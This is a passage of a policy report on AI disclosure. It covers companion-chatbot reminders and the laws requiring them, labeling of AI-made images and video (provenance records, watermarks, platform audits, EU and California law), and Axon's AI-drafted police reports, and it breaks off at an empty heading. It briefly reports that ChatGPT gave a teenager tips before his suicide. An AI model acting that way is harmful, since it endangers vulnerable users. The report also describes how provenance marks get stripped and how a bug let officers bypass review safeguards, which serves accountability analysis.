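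Labels also affect how supportive a message feels. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed that a human had written them, which gives supporters of notices some encouragement. But the studies compared people with different beliefs about the author, and users of companion chatbots usually don't believe that a human is writing to them in the first place.

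An earlier experiment more closely resembled talking to a companion chatbot. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 participants chat online with a person, but told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Talking about feelings had similar benefits in both groups, including for how close participants felt to their partner. Believing that they were talking to a chatbot evidently did not prevent a connection. However, with only 98 participants and a single conversation, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

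In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health or relationships, but participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their dealings with other people more. A reminder might weaken that influence if it made the chatbot seem less humanlike. However, the trial did not test reminders, and people who were already inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike may have differed in other ways.

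Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, which *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also discusses. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. This gives some support for limiting time spent chatting, but participants chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led some of them to chat more.

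None of these five studies tested the repeated notices that New York requires on people who already know their companion is a machine.

### The argument that reminders could do harm

In February 2026 two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that challenged the use of these reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip about them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer, so reminding users that the listener is a machine might lead them to confide more and become more attached.

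User reviews suggest that some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* cites a user who wrote that having an AI to talk to meant not overburdening friends or family, and who checked in with it up to 20 times a day. Reminding this person that the app is a machine would only repeat their reason for using it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users feel comforted by a companion and sad that it is not real, and a reminder during a conversation about loneliness could make the sadness worse. In the most extreme case, they fear that a reminder that the companion is out of reach "in this reality" could prompt suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join it. They cite a young person's final message expressing that wish. They don't oppose all reminders, and they suggest that reminders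 may do less harm in lighter conversations.

There is decent evidence that people become attached to chatbots they know to be machines, so a reminder that only restates the fact is unlikely to prevent attachment. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative because it combines findings about related matters with a few tragic cases. It is a good reason to test reminders on isolated users, but not yet to assume that the reminders are dangerous.

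Assembly member Alex Bores, a supporter of New York's law, accepted that users know they are talking to an AI but argued, in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that "you start to treat it like it is a human". On this view, a reminder interrupts the process by which feelings develop. The governor's announcement of the law, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, likewise listed the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that some people have difficulty telling virtual relationships from real ones, so being told that they are talking to a machine may also be useful to some users.

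Bores's reply is plausible because people can know something without keeping it in mind. But if the reminder works because it interrupts the user, a message suggesting a walk might be just as effective, with less risk of upsetting a lonely user. A company could test this by randomly assigning consenting adult users to get no notice, an "I am an AI" notice, or a neutral pause of the same length, and then comparing attachment, distress and hours of use. If the AI notice did no better than the pause, there would be little reason to keep its wording.

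### From notices to changes in the product

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027. Disclosure is a common feature of these laws. California and New York, which had started with disclosure, added rules in 2026 about how the product behaves with minors.

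California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. Its name honours Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported. OpenAI supported the law. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18 from 1 July 2027:

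- The chatbot does not carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total chatting time is at most two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. This makes them much harder to dismiss than a break reminder. SB 243's three-hour notice would never appear under these limits, because the session would already have ended. Adam's Law instead requires a periodic notice in language suited to children. It also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, and from discouraging breaks.

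Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in the required reminders. It deletes SB 243's reminder for known minors and sets no later date for this, so the deletion should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The replacement starts six months later. During those six months, California will apparently require a notice only where a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, although companies can keep the old reminders running.

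New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed in late October 2026, prohibits twelve "unsafe" features for minors. It bars chatbots from suggesting that they are alive or feel human emotions, claiming a personal relationship with the user, asking unprompted emotional questions, or drawing on personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session. Since unprompted emotional questions are part of the state's 2025 definition of an AI companion, the new law comes close to abolishing companions for minors, whereas the earlier law only labelled them. Its reminder requirement remains in force. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, warned that several prohibitions were broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from a violation.

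All such rules depend on knowing who is a minor. SB 243's extra duties applied only when the operator knew a user was a minor. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. New York will not let companies rely on users' word that they are adults. Adults must therefore give up some privacy to prove their age. New York does require companies to offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

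In October 2025, before either law required it, Character.AI took a blunter measure and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. If the age checks work, ending the chat removes the main route to attachment on that site, but it also takes companions away from teenagers who already rely on them. Adam's Law may encourage other companies to follow. Under that law, an operator that excludes minors has to meet only the age-check requirement and publish how it does so (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

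Such a change has hurt people it was not aimed at before. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, partly to protect children, and the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Many adults felt that they had suddenly lost a partner. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes the sanction as meant to protect children but harmful to vulnerable users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's worry about notices therefore applies even more strongly to sudden changes in the companion itself, and a company that closes a chat needs a plan for the people who were using it.

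There has been little visible enforcement of the older notice rules. The Business Council of New York State opposed New York's second chatbot law in its 2026 memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the first had been in effect for less than six months and needed time to work. According to Levy, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on general consumer protection law. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the office expects the second chatbot law to take effect in June 2027, although the bill's text gives 1 January.

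Companies will have to produce more evidence, but much of it will cover what they did rather than whether it worked. From July 2027, SB 243 requires them to report the number of crisis referrals each year, but not whether reminders changed anyone's behaviour. The audits under Adam's Law are more promising because they must document how a company tested whether its protections for children work. The first audits are due by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most apps that specialise in companionship.

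## Labels on AI-made images and video, from voluntary promise to law

Users of a companion chatbot have usually chosen to talk to a machine, but people scrolling through a feed often can't tell whether a picture or video was made by AI, so a label can give them information they lack. Getting the label to them is harder than showing a reminder in a chatbot, because the chatbot company controls the screen, while a video usually reaches viewers through a platform that had no part in making it.

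On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. One was to use provenance data, watermarks or both so that people could tell whether a picture, video or recording came from AI, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

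The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had settled who would check on them in the meantime. An open letter from the following week, *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, called most of the list too vague to measure. It made an exception for watermarking, which it described as a test of whether the voluntary approach could work.

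### Scoring the promise

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored the companies separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

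The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Content marking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%, but this was inflated because half of the companies made no audio or visual models and passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

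These scores measure public evidence of conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof, and those companies would get no points for doing so. A company could also get full marks for a mediocre system if it wrote a thorough blog post about it. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports and outside tests, so a score could not drop if a journalist found that a feature didn't work.

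The indicators for content marking also did not measure whether an ordinary viewer ever saw a label. They covered marks on audio, marks on images and video, a tool for checking whether a company's own system had made a file, and work with the rest of the industry on a shared standard. Meta earned all four points, yet its platform Instagram later came last in a test of whether viewers saw labels.

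### From the file to the screen

A label can depend on three separate pieces of technology, and different companies often control them.

The first is provenance data, a record attached to the file. In 2021 six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing a standard for such records called Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The body that oversees it is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, so people also call it the C2PA standard. For an AI-made image, it works roughly as follows:

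1. The image generator writes a record of which program made the image, and states that the program used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the image, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate connects that key to the company.
4. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and compute the hash again. If both match, the record came from that company and belongs to that image.

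An editing program that supports the C2PA standard can add a signed entry to a file, so the file carries an audit trail that outsiders can read. Fortune (2024) described the system as tamper-evident, which is more accurate than the common claim that it is tamper-proof. Changing the record breaks the signature, but anyone can delete the record. A screenshot also lacks the record because it is a new file. As Il Sole 24 Ore put it, C2PA is a register of provenance, not an AI detector, and it works only if the creator agrees to be tracked.

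The second piece is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. For its SynthID watermark, Google trained two neural networks together, one to make tiny changes to the pixels and the other to find the resulting pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. Such a watermark can therefore survive a screenshot, but it holds much less information than a C2PA record, and only the matching detector can read it.

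Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026) explained in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it recognises marks from four companies, and that finding no mark does not prove that a person made the file. The image may have come from another company's generator, or someone may have damaged the mark. In August of that year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

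The third piece is the visible label. The platform decides whether to look for the other two marks, whether to tell viewers what it found, and where to put the label. It can also ask uploaders to declare that they used AI, but those who want to deceive viewers have a reason not to.

### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025, reporters at The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted it on eight social platforms using the default settings.

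All eight platforms removed the record, and seven told viewers nothing. The eighth, YouTube, added a label that did not mention AI, "Altered or synthetic content", to the video's description, which viewers had to click to open.

OpenAI had therefore marked the file properly, and the process failed when the platforms received it. Platforms routinely convert uploaded videos to other sizes and formats, which removes attached data unless engineers have arranged to keep it. YouTube must have had some way of recognising the clip, since it added a label even though the reporters had not declared the clip as AI-made. However, few people would see that label.

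OpenAI's other marks did not help. Sora put a visible logo on its videos, but online services were already removing it, and subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without it. OpenAI also embedded an invisible mark but kept the detector to itself, so platforms could not check for it. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the Content Credentials.

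Several of these platforms belonged to companies that had promoted the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on the coalition's steering committee. According to Fortune, TikTok had promised in May 2024 to automatically label uploads that carried Content Credentials from other companies' tools. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time.

### What larger tests found

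Larger tests also found that most labels were missing. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

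The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, came out in March 2026 and used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

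Much of the problem seems to have been poor coordination between generators and platforms. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. But Meta apparently did not attach Content Credentials to images from its own Meta AI. Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The results also depended on the device used for the upload. Labelling can evidently work very well when the generator and the platform both follow the standard, so the technology alone probably doesn't explain the failures elsewhere.

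Both audits were easy tests because they used files from well-known generators, uploaded by someone who wasn't trying to hide their origin. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* looked instead at misinformation already in circulation. Only 16.5% of the AI-made items it identified carried any visible label, and those items had drawn about 34 million views in total. Some of their creators may have removed the marks or used generators that never added any, so the platforms do not deserve all the blame for the lower figure.

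Advertisers have less excuse, since most are identifiable businesses. In 2026, Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Its software flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, and only two carried an AI disclosure (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and its detector will have made mistakes. But even if nine in ten flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would still be below 1%.

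In 2026, after these audits had begun, YouTube made its labels more prominent and started automatically labelling some photorealistic AI content that uploaders had not declared, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026). Automatic labelling matters because relying on uploaders had worked badly. In late 2025, an unlabelled TikTok video with a fake recording of President Trump berating the Cabinet reached more than 3 million viewers within days, according to *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (The Star, 2025).

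### The promise becomes law

The European Union and California have turned parts of the 2023 promise into legal duties through Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act.

| | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | AI developers must mark images, video, audio and text | AI developers must mark images, video and audio |
| Visible labels | Organisations must disclose deepfakes, and AI-made text on matters of public interest | Developers no longer have to offer one |
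| Platforms | No separate duty | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users |
| Cameras | No duty | From 1 January 2028, new devices must let users attach provenance data |
| Start of the main duties | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

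The EU's December date came from an amendment that entered into force six days before the original deadline. The amendment gave generators already on the market four extra months to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* states that this grace period did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes or the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The grace period has now ended, so the marking rule applies to both old and new generators.

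Article 50 requires the developer to add a hidden mark and the "deployer", who uses the system, to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A political party that publishes a fake video of an opponent must therefore disclose that it is fake, but a private individual who makes the same video as a hobby need not. For obviously satirical or artistic work, a discreet disclosure is enough. Publishers can leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

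Article 50 places no duty on the platform that carries the video. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may need to take against systemic risks. That gives regulators some leverage, but it is less direct than an order to label every marked file.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June the final version of a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to use several kinds of mark together, starting with digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Combining marks helps because a watermark may survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. The code has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Google,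 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

Signing the code is a stronger signal of commitment than joining the 2023 White House pledge was. An insincere company could have joined the pledge with almost no consequences, whereas signing the code gives regulators a detailed list of things to check. The European Commission says companies that sign "signal their intent to adhere", and regulators will then focus on whether they do. Meta signed but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reported.

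California passed its law in 2024, with a start date of 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and cameras, which Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out. From that date, developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users had to embed a hidden mark, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking files.

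On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed the visible option, less than two months after it became a legal requirement. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment also removed the million-user threshold, so the law covers small developers too. Developers must make the hidden mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Without the visible option, California relies largely on platforms to tell viewers that an image or video is AI-made.

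The platform duties apply to social media services with at least two million monthly users. AB 853 also prohibits them from knowingly stripping provenance data, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May be Amended* (2025) noted. All eight platforms in the Post's test stripped this data from the video, which is the practice the rule targets. The rule will not help with a screen recording uploaded without provenance data. A penalty of $5,000 a day would be trivial for a company the size of Meta, so the rule's force may depend on whether courts treat each stripped file as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, so a person depicted in a fake has no claim under this law.

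### What a label does to the person who sees it

Even if every platform obeyed and every label appeared, viewers would still have to notice the label, believe it, and change their minds about what the picture seemed to show.

Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and colleagues tested ten label designs on 911 people in *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025). The labels made participants more likely to believe that AI had made or edited a post, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it.

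Labels can also weaken belief in a false claim. For *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels explained how the image was made, while others warned that it could mislead. All of them reduced belief in the claim that came with the image. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

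Labels seem to have less effect on persuasive arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

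These results are compatible because knowing that AI was involved matters more for some content than for other content. If a photograph appears to show a bombed hospital, learning that AI made it removes the main reason to think the bombing happened, but learning that AI wrote an argument for a tax cut doesn't make the argument any better or worse. Labels should therefore help most with fake evidence of events, which the rules on deepfakes are meant to address.

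A deepfake can still influence people who know it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced its influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who accepted that the video was fake. A small label in a feed is unlikely to work better than an explicit warning that people have read and believed.

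Labels can also discredit true content. In a 2024 study of almost 5,000 people in the US and UK, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real pictures they had only retouched, and the company changed the label to "AI info". The new wording is less likely to discredit real photographs but gives viewers less information about fake ones.

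The low success rates in the audits create a further risk that viewers will assume unlabelled images and video are real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar problem with fact-checking in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, they put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the marked headlines, but participants rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than a control group with no warnings did.

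How safely viewers can assume that an unlabelled post is real depends on how many AI-made posts the platform labels. Suppose a feed has 1,000 realistic posts, 200 (20%) of them AI-made, and the platform never labels a real one by mistake. If it labels a third of the AI-made posts, as in Indicator's first audit, about 14% of the unlabelled posts are AI-made. If it labels 67%, the best rate in the second audit, about 8% are. If it labels only 16.5%, the rate Science Feedback found for actual misinformation, about 17% are. A viewer who took every unlabelled post as real would then be wrong about one in six of them, and would do better to remember that any post might be fake.

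Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When some true headlines carried a "verified" mark, the unmarked ones no longer benefited from the warnings on others, because participants could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check. Signed records from cameras could do the same for photographs, and California's rule for new devices will make these records more common from 2028. They will help only if platforms show them to viewers, and for several years most genuine photographs will still come from older cameras that cannot produce them.

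## Police reports drafted by AI: Axon's Draft One

Police departments that use AI to draft reports promise that an officer will read the draft, correct it and sign off to take responsibility for it, which is a stronger measure than a label.

Draft One, the best-known product of this kind, uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a written account of an incident. Its maker, Axon, also makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. In its product sheet, *Draft One*, Axon says the product's safeguards "help ensure that every report is reviewed and approved by a human officer".

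Many people who were not at the scene rely on these reports. The California Public Defenders Association told legislators that prosecutors usually file cases based on the police report alone, without doing their own investigation. Judges also use the reports when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

### From the recording to the signature

According to the May edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software transcribes the recording, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the camera stops.

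1. The officer selects one or more recordings. If the department allows it, the officer can instead continue without a recording and dictate or type an account.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, then picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The software suggests details that the transcript lacks. The officer can type or dictate notes, which the AI works into the draft.
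4. The officer previews the draft and either inserts it into an editor or discards it.
5. The officer checks the text and fills in gaps marked [INSERT], where the recording did not supply the information. The software rejects a report that still contains one of these markers.
6. The officer types their name under a statement. The standard wording says that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection" and will testify to it if needed.
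7. The officer submits the report to a supervisor through Axon's records system, or copies the text into a system made by another company.

Officers cannot finish the normal process without typing their name, which makes this a real sign-off. But in the version for departments that use another company's records system, officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software requires a signature.

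Officers can also sign too early. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and then move the report into the department's own system. Draft One prompts officers to sign when they copy the text, so those who work this way confirm that their edits are finished before they start editing.

### What the officer has to catch

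In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written police report said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had treated dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, as part of the incident. A sergeant said the episode taught the department the importance of correcting such reports, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). The sergeant did not name the software, but any program that works only from sound could make this mistake. Draft One does not process the video, so it cannot use the picture to identify a voice as coming from a television. An officer who was in the room would know this and is meant to correct the report during review.

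The frog error was easy to catch because nobody could believe it. An error that sounds like ordinary police work is more dangerous. For example, a person may say "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening, and a draft could present this as agreement or even a confession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI-written reports, gives a medical example in which an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard.

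Officers may miss errors like these because of automation bias, which also affects doctors who review AI-drafted messages. Axon also asks officers, in its standard statement, to compare the report with their memory, which may be hazy by the end of a shift. A better check is to replay the recording, which Draft One can display beside the draft. But by March 2026 Axon had added a permission for viewing video and images, and it is off by default when a department creates a new user role. Users without this permission can still generate drafts from the transcript, but they may have no way to discover a misheard word in it.

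Axon offers departments two optional tools to make officers read drafts more carefully. The first inserts absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels, and officers cannot submit or copy the report until they have removed them. This makes it harder to sign a draft unread, but officers can find the inserted sentences by skimming. The tool would therefore catch an officer about to approve an obvious error like the frog, but probably not one about to approve a plausible error like the false confession.

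The second tool requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%, or warns them if they have not. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold could apparently comply by moving a couple of sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate has to make needless changes.

### Safeguards that the department controls

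Most of Draft One's safeguards are settings, and a police administrator controls them.

| Safeguard | Setting described in the 2026 guide | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts for felonies or incidents with an arrest | On by default | An administrator can allow both |
| Notice in the report that the officer used Draft One | Optional header or footer | An administrator can turn it on or off, and officers can delete the text |
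| Typed name under a statement | Required | An administrator can rewrite the statement |
| Planted errors | Optional | An administrator can turn them on |
| Minimum amount of editing | Optional | An administrator can choose the threshold and whether to enforce it |
| Storage of the original draft | Off by default | An administrator can turn it on |

The first default limits Draft One to legally minor incidents, which can still be sensitive. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida was stricter than Axon and allowed the software only for incidents without a criminal charge. Many of these reports were about mental health crises and domestic disputes.

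The restriction also depends on what the officer enters. An officer who selects "felony" and is blocked could go back and select "misdemeanor". Axon's log records both requests, so a supervisor could discover the change, but only by looking for it.

The notice has varied even more between departments. Axon told local reporters in 2024 that the tool included a disclaimer, and KVPR (2025), a California public radio station, noted that agencies could choose where in the report to put it. The journalist Tekendra Parmar found that many departments trying out Draft One did not disclose their use of AI, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). That could leave prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware that AI had been used.

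Research on defaults gives limited reassurance here because it mostly concerns people who never get round to changing a setting. An administrator setting up Draft One for a whole department has to open the settings menu anyway, and may have reasons to loosen the rules, such as a backlog of felony reports. Any change then applies to every officer. The safeguards are meant mainly to protect suspects, victims and witnesses, who have no say in the settings and usually can't find out what they are.

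### What the records left out

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and on records it had requested from dozens of police agencies. The investigation found that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. Once an officer copied the draft into another system and closed the window, no record remained of which words came from the AI.

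Axon chose not to store the original draft. In a recorded discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who would have to hand stored drafts over to defence lawyers or other people entitled to see them.

Draft One did have a log, but EFF found that it recorded only three kinds of action:

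- An officer asked for a draft.
- An officer signed the statement.
- Someone changed the settings.

These entries could show that an officer had used Draft One and typed their name, but not whether the officer had corrected anything in between. If a report contained a false statement, the log could not show whether the officer or the AI had introduced it. An officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the software, and a lawyer would struggle to prove otherwise. The signature was not completely reliable either. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts at least three times.

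These departments had trouble finding AI-written reports that carried no disclosure. Palm Beach County required a disclosure at the end of each report, so its records manager searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and told EFF that they could not produce a list. A sergeant in Frederick wrote that the department could identify the reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off.

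The disclosure therefore also served as an index of each department's AI-written reports, which anyone needs before drawing a sample to check. The index missed any report from which an officer had removed the disclosure. Axon kept its own record of which reports used Draft One and exported a list for Frederick on request, so the limitation was in the features the product offered customers.

### Axon's defence

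Axon told the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, in reply to an inquiry, that Draft One's safeguards "make its use visible at every stage" and create several layers of accountability. According to Axon's user guide, the log still records the use of Draft One when an officer deletes the notice from a report. An Axon director defended the lack of saved drafts by pointing to existing practice, in which officers who write reports in a word processor do not have to save every version.

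The first part of this defence has become stronger. EFF had complained that a department would need to search its officers' logs one at a time. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) explains how to create usage reports, and the 2026 editions add that one report can cover all users. A department can now find out how much its officers use the software without relying on the disclosure text.

The word processor comparison is less convincing. EFF answered that a Draft One report comes from both the company's software and the officer, whereas a typed report comes only from the officer. The difference matters because Axon promises that officers check the software's work, a claim nobody makes about reports officers write themselves. That check is the main safeguard, and the original draft is the best evidence of what there was to correct. Axon is right that stored drafts give defence lawyers more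 to argue about, but some of those arguments will concern real errors.

### California requires the first draft

California's SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Utah had already passed a law requiring a disclaimer on AI-written police reports and a certificate from the officer that they had checked the text. California added rules about records. The enacted text, California *Penal Code section 13663*, has four main requirements:

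- **Notice.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- **Signature.** The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first AI-generated draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio, if any, went into the report.

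The bill originally required the notice on every page. The final version also accepts a prominent notice within the body of the text, although the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells staff to put it on each page. The signature requirement is stricter than Axon's standard statement, which an officer can honestly sign if the report matches their recollection, even if the recording contradicts it. Having to verify that the facts are correct gives the officer a reason to replay the recording.

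The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It argued that the notice would make reports seem less reliable and easier for defence lawyers to attack, even when an officer had used AI only to fix grammar. The experiment on headlines labelled "AI-generated" gives this argument some support. But a court can examine a report far more closely than someone scrolling past a headline, and a careful officer can answer the attack by pointing to the corrections they made to the stored draft.

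The association also warned about the cost of storage, training and extra work. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final debate, estimated that adopting policies and ensuring that tools complied could cost about 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total. A total of $150,000 would average $250 per agency.

The section sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep its drafts and does not require a supervisor to read them. Journalists will find them hard to get because California exempts police narratives from its public records law. Lawyers and judges in individual cases are the most likely to use the drafts.

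### Could Draft One already comply?

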